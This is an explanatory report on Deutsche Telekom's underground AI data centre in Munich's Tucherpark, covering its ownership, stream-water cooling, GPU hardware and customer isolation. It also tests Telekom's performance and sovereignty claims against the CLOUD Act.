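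On February 24, 2026, twenty days after the Munich opening, SWI Stoneweg Icona Group announced that it had agreed to buy a majority stake in Polarise. SWI is an investment company listed in Amsterdam that manages about €11 billion and is developing large data centers in five European countries. The terms include €100 million of new equity and value Polarise at €500 million once the investment is complete, according to SWI Group's *Euronext Amsterdam listed SWI Stoneweg Icona Group moves into AI compute* (2026).

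At that valuation, €100 million buys only a fifth of the company. To get a majority, SWI would also have to acquire shares worth more than €150 million from the existing owners. It did not publish the total price or the exact size of its stake. SWI also committed €1 billion to new Polarise sites, separate from the €1 billion for Munich.

Baxtel describes Polarise as majority-owned by SWI since February 2026, but it probably misread the announcement, which was only of an agreement to buy. In a June 2026 press release about another deal, SWI Group still wrote that it "has also agreed to acquire" the majority. The purchase may have closed since, but SWI's two releases do not confirm it.

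Once the sale is complete, SWI, a financial investor, will control the company that keeps the power and cooling running in Munich. This does not in itself give SWI access to customers' data, because access depends on who administers the servers and the cloud software.

### Private investment and public customers

Sewing and Söder stressed that the project was private, as did research minister Dorothee Bär in Berlin. eMove360's *Industrial AI Cloud by Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA* (2026) repeated the point at the opening.

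Sewing was speaking for the business initiative Made for Germany, which had a credibility problem. Höttges told analysts in August 2025 that German industry had promised to invest about 630 billion, but admitted that much of this was existing or already committed spending. The Munich center was a new project that the initiative could show, and politicians could welcome it without having to fund it from the budget.

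Private money also made it easier to move quickly. A subsidy for a single company often needs the European Commission's approval, and the EU's gigafactory program was still far from choosing sites. Schindera called the Munich project a "speedboat" and wrote that it was independent of that program. Michel Boutouil, the chief executive of Polarise, said Europe could not wait two or three years for the gigafactories.

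The claim appears to be correct in the sense that no one has announced a government grant for building the center. But the German state is Telekom's largest shareholder, as the federal government and its development bank KfW together held more than a quarter of the shares in 2025. Telekom's management decided on the investment and the company paid its part from its own funds, but the state shares in any profit or loss.

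The center may also benefit from a general tax break. Telekom's finance chief, Christian Illek, said on the August call that companies in Germany can now write off up to 30 percent of an investment in the first year, but no more than three times the normal rate. Companies normally write off equipment with a five-year life at 20 percent a year. On €100 million of such equipment, the owner could deduct €30 million in the first year instead of €20 million. At a tax rate of 30 percent, that postpones €3 million of tax, which is useful but too little to determine whether a project goes ahead.

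Public customers are more important. Telekom and SAP designed part of the offer for government bodies from the start, and T-Systems advertised the GPUs to public institutions in its flyer. At least some of the center's income comes from a public body through the Soofi contract with Leibniz University Hannover, even if private companies paid for the construction.

That is not a hidden subsidy if the university pays a market price for computing it needs. A public contract can still make a private investment much safer, especially if it fills many of the chips in the first months, when the provider has few other customers. It is therefore fair to call the center "privately financed" when describing how the companies built it, but the term would be misleading if it suggested that no public money pays for its use.

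## Converting the underground data center, mid-2025 to February 2026

According to Commerz Real, the building that Polarise leased in the Tucherpark dates from 1991 and housed HypoVereinsbank's computers until June 2024. It lies under the right bank of the Eisbach stream, and people reached it through a tunnel under the water.

Brühl, Krass and colleagues wrote in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the bank sold the whole 14-hectare Tucherpark to Commerz Real and Hines at the end of 2019 for about €1 billion. The bank stayed in the data center as a tenant. After the bank left and the Hilton hotel next door closed, the district was a "ghost town", Nina Job wrote in *Wie der neue Tucherpark wird* in the Munich newspaper Abendzeitung (2026).

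The data center covers 10,700 square meters on six basement levels, according to Commerz Real. The Süddeutsche Zeitung and the Abendzeitung also report six floors, and heise online reports "more than five." Only two of the floors hold AI servers. A heise reporter who visited the site described four computer rooms on two floors, although Rauch and Meister, who run the redevelopment for Commerz Real and Hines, had written just before the opening that all six floors would get Nvidia processors. The other four floors presumably hold the power and cooling equipment or are empty.

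DW's *Is this Germany's most advanced AI factory?* (2026) puts the center 30 meters below ground and describes 14 "pods", or blocks of racks, each with 512 GPUs on 80 square meters. Together the pods hold 7,168 GPUs on about 1,100 square meters, less than a third of the area of two average floors. If DW's numbers are right, the remaining GPUs, nearly 3,000, must be outside the pods.

### What the builders had to change

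Converting a data center for AI mostly means supplying far more electricity to each square meter and removing the heat. At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the lower of the two estimates derived from heise's figures, a pod would draw about 770 kilowatts. That is nearly 10 kilowatts per square meter, as much as five or six electric kettles running continuously. DW wrote that each pod performs like an ordinary data center of 1,000 square meters. By that comparison, the 14 pods would match 14,000 square meters of ordinary data center, more than the area of the whole building.

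The old equipment was unsuitable for the AI cloud. Kühn wrote that the builders gutted and fundamentally modernized the data center. In such a conversion, builders remove the old racks, cables, air conditioners and switchgear, and check whether the floors can carry the new machines. An Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, weighs about 140 kilograms, and a rack can hold several. Telekom and Polarise did not list what they kept.

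The bank must already have had a grid connection, but its size isn't public, and a 15-megawatt AI center may need a larger one. Munich's municipal utility, SWM, told the Süddeutsche Zeitung in October 2025 that it could in principle supply enough electricity for a new data center, and that the need for new lines would depend on the location and requirements. It gave no information about Telekom's project.

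Data center operators limit electrical losses by bringing power into the building at high voltage and placing transformers close to the computer rooms, so that the large currents needed at low voltage travel only a short distance. Fifteen megawatts would mean a current of more than 21,000 amperes at 400 volts, the usual voltage for heavy equipment in Europe, but under 900 amperes at 10,000 volts. Operators also need batteries that take over at once if the grid fails, and usually generators for longer outages.

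Denser equipment also needs different cooling, because air carries very little heat. To remove 770 kilowatts with air that warms by 15 °C as it passes through the servers, fans would have to move more than 40 cubic meters every second, enough to fill a small bedroom. Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat per liter, so builders of AI centers bring it as close to the chips as they can, either to coolers beside the racks or, in some newer machines, through metal plates on the chips.

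The Munich data center uses air for at least the last stage of cooling the servers. A photo in Deutsche Telekom's media kit shows a product manager pulling a fan out of a machine, and Nvidia designed the DGX B200 for air cooling.

The builders also had to connect the GPUs to one another, because a large training job runs on hundreds or thousands of them at once. Deutsche Telekom planned 75 kilometers of fiber-optic cable for the GPUs and the site, and had robots from Agile Robots, which later became a customer, do some of the work. Four fiber connections link the center to the outside. Telekom gives their capacity as "400 GB" each, which almost certainly means 400 gigabits per second. If so, they could carry 200 gigabytes per second together, though a customer's own connection would be much slower in practice.

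The last item is a new above-ground entrance for trucks, with a driveway and offices, which Commerz Real announced as a replacement for the tunnel. On opening day, Commerz Real still described the entrance in the future tense, and Telekom's photos from the opening show three of its managers in "the tunnel to the AI factory". The new entrance was probably unfinished, so workers would have had to bring in the first servers another way.

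### Fifteen or twenty megawatts

Commerz Real wrote in February 2026 that the center's output would rise in stages to as much as 15 megawatts, which it called typical of a medium-sized data center. heise estimated 15 to 20 megawatts, and Telekom gives 20 for the expanded center. The simplest explanation for the difference is that 15 megawatts was the limit for the first stage and 20 is the limit for both stages combined.

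The figures may also measure different things. Data center operators measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power the whole building draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. *Polarise AI Hub MUC*, an entry in Data Center Map's commercial directory, gives a PUE of 1.2 for Munich. At that ratio, if the whole building draws 15 megawatts, 12.5 reach the computers and the rest goes to cooling and losses. If the computers alone draw 15 megawatts, the building needs 18, which is within heise's range.

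A PUE of 1.2 is good, and it is believable for a center next to a cold stream. But the directory gives no source for the figure and doesn't indicate whether anyone measured it. In its announcements, Telekom promises only "maximum energy efficiency". PUE also depends on the load, because pumps and transformers use some power even when few servers are running. A center with half-empty rooms would probably have a PUE above 1.2.

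Neither explanation fits well with Telekom's statement that it is doubling the number of chips. Five more megawatts for nearly 10,000 more chips would be about 500 watts each, but the B300 chips Telekom has chosen can each draw more than a kilowatt, not counting the rest of the server. Either the first stage needs much less than 15 megawatts, or the expansion adds far fewer than 10,000 chips. Bernhard noted that Telekom did not give the exact number. Telekom may be doubling only the more powerful type, which would keep the total well below 20,000.

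### Where the electricity comes from

Telekom says the center runs entirely on renewable energy. This normally means that the operator has a contract to pay for as much renewable electricity as it uses, while the center receives the same mix of electricity as everyone else in Munich. Some contracts help finance new wind or solar farms, while others only buy certificates from old hydroelectric plants that would have produced the same electricity anyway. Kühn's announcement does not say what kind of contract Telekom or Polarise has.

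The owners plan solar panels on many roofs in the Tucherpark and a small power plant at the weir in the Eisbach. A photo caption in the Abendzeitung says the plant would use the center's waste heat, but Rauch and Meister call it a hydropower plant, which makes more sense at a weir. It could supply only a tiny part of what the center needs. If 10 cubic meters of water per second fell two meters, which is a guess, the water would release just under 200 kilowatts, a little over one percent of 15 megawatts. A real turbine would capture somewhat less.

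### From the stream to the chip

The weir dams the Eisbach so that the center can draw cooling water from it. Nina Job reported that underground pipes already carried stream water to the data center when the bank was there. The pipes were probably the most valuable thing Polarise took over besides the building, because a new intake would have required construction in a protected landscape.

Telekom and Polarise have not published a diagram of the cooling system, but such systems usually work like this. Pumps send the stream water through filters to a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates. The stream water flows on one side of each plate and clean water from the building's own pipes flows on the other. Heat passes through the metal, but the water doesn't mix, so sand and leaves can't clog the pipes in the computer rooms. The cooled clean water flows to coolers near the racks and chills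 the air there. Fans in the servers blow this air over metal fins attached to the chips. The warmed air returns to the coolers, where the clean water absorbs the heat and carries it back to the plates, and the stream water takes it outside.

A center that gives off 15 megawatts of heat would warm the stream water by about 3.6 °C if one cubic meter flowed through the heat exchanger each second. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes about 4.2 million joules, and 15 megawatts is 15 million joules per second. At 20 megawatts, the water would warm by about 4.8 °C. Doubling the flow would halve both increases.

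The flow of one cubic meter per second is an assumption, since neither the owners nor Telekom has announced how much water the center may take. The stream's overall warming also depends on how much water flows past the intake. If the Eisbach carried 10 cubic meters per second in total, it would be only about 0.4 °C warmer once the water had mixed.

Cooling with stream water uses little electricity because it mainly requires pumps, and refrigeration machines can stay off. It works only while the stream has water and is clearly colder than the air the servers need. Munich periodically drains its city streams to clean them. DW wrote that the Eisbach cools the center "naturally", but Rauch and Meister say only that the cooling is to come "partly" from the stream. Other equipment probably handles hot days and interruptions.

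### Permits and a dispute over the weir

German water law requires a permit to take heat from a stream or add heat to it. Temperature change is an important criterion, according to a leaflet on heating with stream water from LfU, Bavaria's environment agency. The authorities can usually approve a project easily if it cools the stream by less than 3 °C after mixing, or by less than 1.5 °C in waters with trout and related fish.

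These values are for heat pumps, which make a stream colder, so they do not set a limit for the Munich center, but they roughly indicate when an authority starts to look more closely. For 15 megawatts of heat to warm the whole stream by less than 1.5 °C, it would need to carry at least 2.4 cubic meters per second. Half that flow would be enough to keep the warming below 3 °C. In summer, warming is also more dangerous than cooling because the water is already warm and holds less oxygen for fish.

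The bank's data center presumably had a permit for its cooling water. German water permits specify the type and extent of water use, so if the AI center puts much more heat into the stream than the bank did, it probably needed a new or amended permit. The center's limits for flow and temperature are not public.

An older dispute suggests how important the water was to the bank. Munich's university of applied sciences wanted to build a hydropower plant with a surfing wave in the Tucherpark. The city's climate and environment department thought it the best of several competing proposals, but the bank refused. Kugler (2021) explained in *Eine neue Surfwelle für München Tucherpark*, a letter to city councillors, that the bank feared for the safety of its data center and had secured a registered right on the Eisbach that ruled out any disturbance. She wrote that nobody could build a power plant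 there as long as that right and the lease lasted.

The bank's lease ran at least until mid-2024, and its departure removed an obstacle to the hydropower plant the owners now want. It isn't known whether the registered right still exists or who holds it. The new data center depends on the same water, so a turbine at the weir must not interrupt the supply, and Polarise has the same reason to worry about construction in the stream as the bank did.

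### Heating the district

The owners want to use the center's waste heat to warm the redeveloped Tucherpark. Christian Meister of Hines told the Abendzeitung that enough would be left over for parts of the neighboring Lehel quarter.

Running at 15 megawatts around the clock, the center would give off about 130 million kilowatt-hours of heat a year. The owners plan around 600 apartments, which would need 4.2 million kilowatt-hours a year, about three percent of the total, if each used 7,000 for heating and hot water. Offices, the hotel and a medical center would add to the demand, but there would still be enough heat left to make Meister's claim about the Lehel plausible.

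The low temperature of the waste heat is a harder problem. Air leaves the servers at perhaps 35 to 45 °C, and some heat is lost on the way into a heating network. Well-insulated new buildings with underfloor heating can use water at that temperature, but hot tap water and old radiators require higher temperatures. Rauch and Meister therefore include heat pumps in their plans, which can raise the temperature, typically using one kilowatt-hour of electricity for every three or four of heat delivered. In summer, when hardly anyone needs heating, most of the heat will still go into the stream.

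No heat appears to have reached the neighborhood yet, and in February 2026 there were no apartments above the data center. Nina Job reported that month that the owners planned three small buildings with about 30 apartments on top of it, and that residential construction would begin only in the second phase. The city had approved 200 of the 600 apartments. Meister expected the first renovated commercial buildings to be finished in early 2027. DW nevertheless wrote in February 2026 that the servers "provide heat to the apartments above", and Data Center Map and Commerz Real also describe the heating in the present tense.

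Telekom has been more careful. Kühn announced that the waste heat would supply the Tucherpark "in the future", and a dpa report in the Bayerische Staatszeitung still described it that way in November 2026, nine months after the opening. Rauch and Meister also call it a prospect.

Polarise's *Konsultationsprozess zur nationalen Rechenzentrumsstrategie* (2025), a statement for the government's consultation on data centers, calls the Munich site "Heat-Ready by Design", meaning that the builders planned it so that it can feed heat into a network. Polarise also wrote that reusing heat often fails in practice because the infrastructure is missing, which is largely the case at the Tucherpark for now. According to Commerz Real, heat from Polarise's data center in Oslo warms the international airport.

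The law probably puts little pressure on the partners to reuse energy. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, required data centers that start operating from July 2026 to reuse at least 10 percent of their energy, with some exceptions. The Munich data center opened five months before that date. The owners still have a commercial reason to finish the network, since they expect it to lower running costs for their tenants.

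### "Built in six months"

Telekom's claim that it built the AI factory in six months can be right only if the count starts with the renovation rather than the original idea. Data Center Map dates the start of work to August 2025, which gives six months, but the directory may have counted back from Telekom's claim. heise says only that work began in mid-2025. Polarise signed the lease in October, so if the August date is right, the builders started about two months earlier, presumably under a preliminary agreement. In the Bavarian state government's release, Bavaria's digital minister, Fabian Mehring, gave a shorter count, praising "only three months" from announcement to opening, although the builders had been at work since the summer.

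The six months also exclude the bank's earlier construction work. Digging six floors beside a stream in a protected park, keeping the groundwater out and getting the permits would have taken years. Polarise started with the finished structure, the tunnel, the pipes to the Eisbach and some kind of grid connection. In its consultation statement, Polarise recommends reusing developed sites because that shortens construction and avoids carbon emissions.

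The center was not finished after six months. On opening day, heise's reporter found the computer rooms still far from complete, and Telekom did not say how many of the nearly 10,000 GPUs were running. It would be more accurate to say that Telekom and its partners took about six months to get part of an old data center ready for its first AI customers.

That is still fast, given that the partners had to order scarce chips, replace the power and cooling systems, and get a large network of GPUs working reliably, underground and partly at the same time. Opening room by room also made sense, because the first customers could start paying while work continued in the others. But other operators could match the six months only with a similar building. Few cities have an empty data center beside a stream, and Höttges said in November 2026 that this one is full with the expansion.

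## The computers switched on in February 2026

Telekom's nearly 10,000 GPUs are in Nvidia DGX B200 systems for large AI models and Nvidia RTX PRO servers, whose chips are closely related to those in graphics cards. Telekom counts each chip as one GPU, although a B200 does several times as much AI work as an RTX PRO card.

### The two kinds of machine

A DGX B200 contains eight GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,440 gigabytes in total, and draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA. Each GPU can read its whole memory in about 0.02 seconds. This speed matters for language models because the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every word fragment the model generates.

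Memory size determines which jobs fit. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a single B200 can run it. Training the same model takes far more memory, because the machine also stores corrections and running averages for every parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes in total, which is more than a whole DGX B200 has. Two machines would have enough memory but would need about 12 years to process 10 trillion fragments, so developers use many more.

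The eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, at a combined 14.4 terabytes per second. This lets them run one model together, with each GPU holding an eighth of every layer. Each GPU calculates its part of a layer's result and sends it to the other seven before they all start on the next layer. They do this many times for each word fragment, so over a slow connection they would spend most of their time waiting for data.

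Each RTX PRO server holds several RTX PRO 6000 cards, heise online reported. A card has 96 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 600 watts. Unlike the B200, it has circuits for tracing rays of light through a 3D scene, so a planner who wants to walk through a digital twin of a factory needs this card. The cards have no NVLink and exchange data about 14 times more slowly than B200s in the same machine, but this hardly matters for jobs that fit on one card, such as a model that checks photos of weld seams, or a robot simulation in which each card runs its own copy of the robot's surroundings.

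Telekom has not published how many of each type it bought, but DW's description of the building allows a guess. Each of the 14 pods has 512 GPUs, the same number as 64 DGX B200s. That would make two of the 32-machine blocks used in the SuperPOD, Nvidia's standard design for large clusters. If all the pods hold DGX systems, Munich has 896 of them with 7,168 GPUs, plus nearly 2,800 RTX PRO cards.

The power supply fits such a mixture better than it fits a center with hardly any RTX PRO cards. If all 10,000 GPUs were B200s, their 1,250 machines could draw almost 18 megawatts, well over the 15 Commerz Real gives for the center. The guessed mixture would draw roughly 15 megawatts at most. That would leave nothing for cooling if all the machines ran at full power at once, but they rarely do.

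### Making a thousand machines work as one

A large training job has to run on many machines, so the network between them matters about as much as the chips. If 100 machines train a model with 20 billion parameters, the model is small enough for each machine to hold a full copy. Each machine works through different examples and calculates its own corrections to the parameters. Before the next step, the machines have to average these corrections so that all the copies stay identical. At two bytes per parameter, each machine's corrections come to 40 gigabytes, and with the usual method each machine sends about 80 gigabytes per step.

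When NVIDIA announced the project in June 2025, it described the network only as "NVIDIA networking". In its performance projections for the DGX B200, the company assumes InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, at 400 gigabits per second. If Munich has one such connection per GPU, a machine can send 400 gigabytes per second, and the averaging takes about 0.2 seconds. Over an ordinary office network it would take more than ten minutes, and a training run has hundreds of thousands of steps.

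Even the fast network is about 18 times slower than NVLink, so engineers try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside one machine. They try to use the network only for exchanges that can be delayed or can run while the chips are calculating.

The center has around 20 petabytes of storage, Schindera wrote, or about two terabytes per GPU. Text needs very little of it, since ten trillion word fragments fill around 40 terabytes, or 0.2% of the total. The saved states of a training run take up much more. Some hardware in a large cluster degrades every day, according to NVIDIA, so developers regularly save everything they would need to resume after a failure. Each save takes 1.6 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, so a team that saved every hour for a month and deleted nothing would fill more than a petabyte. Camera images from factories and the results of large simulations can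 also run to petabytes.

### Dividing the machines among customers

Telekom rents the cluster to companies that may be competitors, so it has to keep them from seeing each other's data or slowing down each other's work. AI clusters commonly use Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines and restarts programs that crash. Its control plane receives instructions and records what is running where.

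The cheapest way to divide a Kubernetes cluster is by namespaces, which work roughly like folders with access rights. All the customers share one control plane. The software company vCluster argues that this is good enough for departments that trust each other, but paying customers who can run any program they like need a stronger boundary. An operator could instead build a separate cluster for every customer, but the costs rise with each new one. This trade-off is real, although vCluster has an interest in making both options look bad because it sells a solution in between.

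vCluster's software gives each customer a separate control plane on shared management computers. This looks to the customer like a complete private cluster with its own administrators and rules. In an arrangement vCluster calls "Private Nodes", the customer also gets whole DGX machines that nobody else uses.

On October 21, 2026, vCluster Labs announced that it had helped Telekom put DSX OS into operation in Munich. DSX OS is Nvidia's collection of mostly open-source programs for running AI data centers with many customers. vCluster Labs' *vCluster Automates Private AI Cloud Services on Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud* (2026) says that any organization can now get its own private AI cloud in Munich.

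With these tools, a booking would go roughly as follows. A control program picks free machines and installs an operating system on them. BlueField processors, small separate computers on the network cards, then block all traffic between these machines and those of other customers. Even a customer with full control of a rented server can't change the blocking rules, because the rules don't run on the server's main processor. vCluster's software starts the control plane, and the customer can then submit jobs. When the contract ends, the operator erases the machines and assigns them to someone else.

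Giving each customer whole machines suits large customers. The engineering firm that wants 200 GPUs would get 25 machines with eight GPUs each and use every GPU. A small company that needs one GPU would have to pay for eight, unless Telekom lets several customers share a machine. DSX OS includes programs that can assign even a fraction of a GPU, but sharing brings back some of the risk that separate machines avoid.

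The announcement came more than eight months after the opening, so Telekom must have divided the machines among its first customers in some other way, possibly with more manual work.

vCluster Labs released a newer version in November, at first to a limited group. Lagonsin (2026), in *vCluster launches v5.0 for private AI cloud buyers*, reported that it lets customers set up machines and start clusters without filing a support request. To promote it, the company cited research by the consultancy McKinsey which found that renting out bare machines leaves a gross margin of only about 14 percent after depreciation. If that holds for Munich, Telekom has a good reason to sell software and support along with its GPUs.

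### What 0.5 exaFLOPS means

Telekom did not say which number format it used for its 0.5 exaFLOPS figure. The FLOPS figure for a B200 can vary by a factor of more than 200 depending on the format.

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers (FP), a kind of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. FP64 uses 64 bits and stores pi as 3.141592653589793. FP16 stores it as 3.140625. The most common version of FP8 stores it as 3.25, because its values between 2 and 4 are 0.25 apart. FP4 has just 15 different values, and the nearest to pi is 3.

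Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process far more of them per second. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well. Each result is a sum of many products, so the rounding errors partly cancel, and the software rescales groups of numbers to make the best use of the few values a short number can represent. Rounding errors can do more harm in a simulation, because a small error in one time step can grow in the steps that follow. Engineers therefore still use FP64 for many simulations.

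For a machine with eight GPUs, NVIDIA (2026) lists two values for each of the short formats: 144 and 72 petaFLOPS (thousandths of an exaFLOPS) at FP4, and 72 and 36 at FP8. The reference page *NVIDIA DGX B200* labels the higher FP4 value "sparse" and the lower one "dense". Sparse values apply only to models in which half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so that the chip can skip them. Few developers build models that way, so the dense values are fairer to use.

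The hardware vendor Exxact gives 320 petaFLOPS at FP64 for eight B200s. This must be a misprint for teraFLOPS, which are a thousand times smaller, since otherwise the chip would be faster with long numbers than with short ones. The FP32 value has the same mistake. With both corrected, and the FP16 value halved to make it dense, 10,000 B200s would reach the following theoretical maximums:

| Format | One B200 (teraFLOPS) | 10,000 B200s (exaFLOPS) | Multiple of Telekom's 0.5 |
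|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| FP32 | 80 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| FP16 | 2,250 | 22.5 | 45 |
| FP8 | 4,500 | 45 | 90 |
| FP4 | 9,000 | 90 | 180 |

Telekom's figure is closest to FP64 performance but doesn't match it exactly. RTX PRO cards are very slow at FP64 arithmetic, so the guessed mix of machines would reach only about 0.3 exaFLOPS. FP32 fits no better, because the RTX PRO cards are faster than the B200 in that format and would push the total above 0.8 exaFLOPS. Telekom may have rounded generously or used preliminary chip figures.

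A comparison on the T-Systems website also points to FP64. It equates the center with 2.3 million standard desktop computers, or 217 billion operations per second for each computer. That is about right for an older four-core office PC doing 64-bit arithmetic.

If so, Telekom's publicity greatly understates what the center can do for AI. At FP8 the guessed mixture would reach about 35 exaFLOPS, 70 times the advertised 0.5 exaFLOPS. heise online's description of the advertised figure as computing power "for AI algorithms" is therefore misleading.

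Munich's ranking against the public supercomputers also depends on the number format. At 64-bit precision, JUPITER reaches one exaFLOPS, at least two and a half times Munich's theoretical maximum. At FP8, JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips would reach about 48 exaFLOPS, not far above Munich. HammerHAI's figure of more than 15 exaFLOPS is almost certainly for a short format too, so Munich is probably more powerful than HammerHAI.

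Schilling (2026) reported in *NVIDIA B300* that the new chips are B300s. Nvidia removed nearly all the 64-bit capacity from that model to make room for AI arithmetic, so Telekom will have to quote performance in a lower-precision format if it wants the expansion to look impressive.

### A chatbot for 450 million people

Kühn says the center has enough computing power for all 450 million people in the EU to chat with an AI assistant at once, but this is wrong by Telekom's own figure of 0.5 exaFLOPS. Divided equally, that gives each person about 1.1 billion operations per second. A fairly small language model that uses 10 billion parameters for each word fragment needs about 20 billion operations per fragment, so each person would wait 18 seconds for a fragment and about 40 minutes for a 100-word answer.

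The result is much better at FP8. If all the GPUs were B200s running at their theoretical maximum, each citizen would get 100 billion operations per second. That is enough for five fragments per second, about as fast as most people read. Real programs fall well short of the maximum. With the guessed mixture of machines running at a third of its peak, each citizen would get a little over one fragment per second, which is slow but usable.

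Memory is the harder limit. With 450 million people on 10,000 GPUs, each chip would serve 45,000 conversations at once. The model takes up 10 of a B200's 180 gigabytes, which leaves 3.8 megabytes per conversation. The chip stores intermediate results for every fragment of a conversation to avoid recalculating them, and a typical model of this size needs about 65 kilobytes per fragment at FP8. The memory would be full after fewer than 60 fragments, or about 45 words for the question and answer together. Some newer models need several times less memory per fragment, but they would still manage only a brief exchange.

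Telekom could have truthfully made a weaker claim, that the center could give every EU citizen a modest daily allowance if it had no other customers. If people's use were spread evenly over the day, even 0.5 exaFLOPS would be enough for 4,800 fragments per citizen per day, or several long answers from a small model.

### Fifty percent more than what

In November 2025 Schindera announced "around 50 percent more AI computing power for Germany". T-Systems now writes that the country's available AI computing capacity rose by 50 percent "almost overnight" with the launch. The "almost overnight" claim is wrong, since heise online's reporter found the computer rooms far from complete at the opening. The 50 percent figure is harder to judge because Telekom has not published the baseline.

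Counted in chips, the baseline is about 20,000 GPUs. JUPITER alone has more than that, so the baseline can't include it. heise online's narrower comparison, with capacity that customers could book, also suggests that JUPITER is excluded. Nvidia's announcement of June 2025 also called the planned center "Germany's single largest AI deployment", which is hard to reconcile with JUPITER unless public research machines don't count. By November, when JUPITER had opened, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke more cautiously of "one of Germany's largest GPU deployments".

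Counting in exaFLOPS gives a different answer. If 0.5 exaFLOPS is 50 percent, the baseline is one exaFLOPS, the round figure usually given for JUPITER. Someone at Telekom may have divided one number by the other, which would make JUPITER the entire baseline and leave out every other AI computer in Germany.

heise online's wording makes it more likely that JUPITER is left out, but the match with one exaFLOPS could be more than a coincidence. Adding JUPITER's chips to the 20,000 would reduce the increase from 50 to about 23 percent. Even the narrower claim about bookable capacity is impossible to check from outside, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not publish how many GPUs they rent out from their data centers around Frankfurt.

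## The opening and the claim of digital sovereignty

A humanoid robot called Agile ONE pressed the button that started the Munich center on February 4, 2026, according to T-Systems' *Germany's first AI factory for manufacturing*. Finance minister Lars Klingbeil said the visit had convinced him that private investment was picking up too. He also said the center would help innovative companies and that it "strengthens digital sovereignty", Kühn reported.

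Klingbeil had reason to welcome the money, since he said the government's investment plan needed both public and private investment to succeed. But one data center is weak evidence of a general recovery in investment. His claim about sovereignty is harder to judge because the speakers that day meant different things by the term.

Markus Söder, the Bavarian minister-president, called the center a "data Fort Knox", after the American government's gold depository, and praised Telekom's attitude to European data sovereignty, according to the *Newsletter der Bayerischen Staatsregierung* (2026). Tim Höttges emphasized ability more, saying that the company was "proving here that Europe can do AI". In September 2026, at the Digital X event in Cologne, he defined sovereignty as control over data, processes and the use of technology, rather than protectionism or Germanness, according to Deutsche Telekom's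 *Medienbriefing Digitale Souveränität*.

A data center can protect data well and still depend on a foreign supplier. It therefore helps to ask separately where the data are stored, whose law applies to them, who operates the system, and who can withhold the technology. Telekom proposed a similar breakdown in its briefing. The natural comparison for the Munich center is an American cloud provider's data center in Frankfurt, where a German company can also rent Nvidia GPUs.

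### Where the data are

The processors and the storage are in Munich, and Telekom has promised that the data will never leave Germany. There is no reason to doubt this for the files that customers upload. But an American provider can also keep a customer's files in Frankfurt, so location alone gives Munich no advantage.

In *T Cloud Public*, an analysis of Telekom's general-purpose cloud, the market research firm CCS Insight calls data residency the easy part of sovereignty. It considers operations and infrastructure more fragile, including the systems that check users' identities and control what they can access.

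Running a cloud also produces data that no customer uploaded, such as login records and error reports. Suppose a machine builder's simulation crashes and an engineer sends Nvidia a copy of the GPU's memory to help find the fault. Part of a confidential design could then end up in California, although the original file never left Munich. T-Systems can prevent this with strict support rules, but it has not published the rules it uses.

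Location also does little to protect data if the cloud's customer is American. Perplexity planned to answer German users' questions on the Munich machines, but it would still be able to read the questions and answers.

### What the CLOUD Act allows

The CLOUD Act is a 2018 American law on access to data that companies store abroad. It followed a dispute between Microsoft and the FBI, which had a warrant for an email account whose contents were on a server in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand over the contents, lost in the first court and won on appeal. While the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored. The court then closed the case.

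The meaning of "control" is therefore decisive. Legal scholars at the University of Cologne examined it in a March 2025 opinion for Germany's interior ministry. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others whether it can do so in practice. In 1959, an appeals court found it sufficient that a company officer could have a branch send its records to headquarters for any business purpose.

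An American parent company can normally give its German subsidiary such an instruction, so a server in Frankfurt offers little legal protection. Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, a legal briefing for Swiss authorities, interprets the law the same way.

### Whether T-Mobile US gives American authorities a lever

Telekom owns the majority of T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile phone companies. The parent is German and the subsidiary American, the reverse of Microsoft's situation in Ireland. T-Mobile US cannot order its parent or T-Systems to hand over files from Munich. An American order to T-Mobile US would help obtain those files only if its own staff or computers had access to the Munich systems.

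American authorities could instead approach Telekom or T-Systems directly, but a court would first need jurisdiction over the company. The Cologne scholars distinguish between general jurisdiction, which covers all claims against a company, and specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with what it does in the US.

The most relevant case on general jurisdiction is *Daimler AG v. Bauman*. Daimler was sued in California for its alleged involvement, through its Argentine subsidiary, in human rights abuses. Another subsidiary, Mercedes-Benz USA, sold Daimler's cars in the state. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that these sales would not justify general jurisdiction even if they counted as Daimler's own. The scholars conclude that an American subsidiary is not enough for general jurisdiction, although a branch of the parent company might be. T-Mobile US is much more important to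 Telekom than Mercedes-Benz USA was to Daimler, but the ruling still favors Telekom.

Specific jurisdiction is a bigger risk. In *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, a German IT company had no office or sales network in the US and took payment in euros. It had nevertheless gained 156 American customers through its English-language website between 2014 and 2017, and that was enough for an American court. (The scholars attribute this ruling to the Supreme Court, but their citation is to a federal appeals court.)

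If T-Systems rents Munich GPUs to American customers, a court could claim jurisdiction over matters connected with that business. Telekom named Perplexity as one of its first partners, so such a connection may already exist. It is much less clear that a court could use that connection to demand an unrelated German manufacturer's files.

T-Mobile US matters more for enforcement. The scholars write that it is hard to imagine how the US could enforce an order against a company with no connection to the country, but T-Mobile US is Telekom's most valuable asset. A US court that had established jurisdiction over Telekom could impose fines that it would find hard to ignore.

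The US government could also pressure Deutsche Telekom without going to court. The company's subsidiary T-Mobile US needs federal approval for large mergers and for the radio frequencies it uses, and an administration could withhold that approval. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this over data in Munich.

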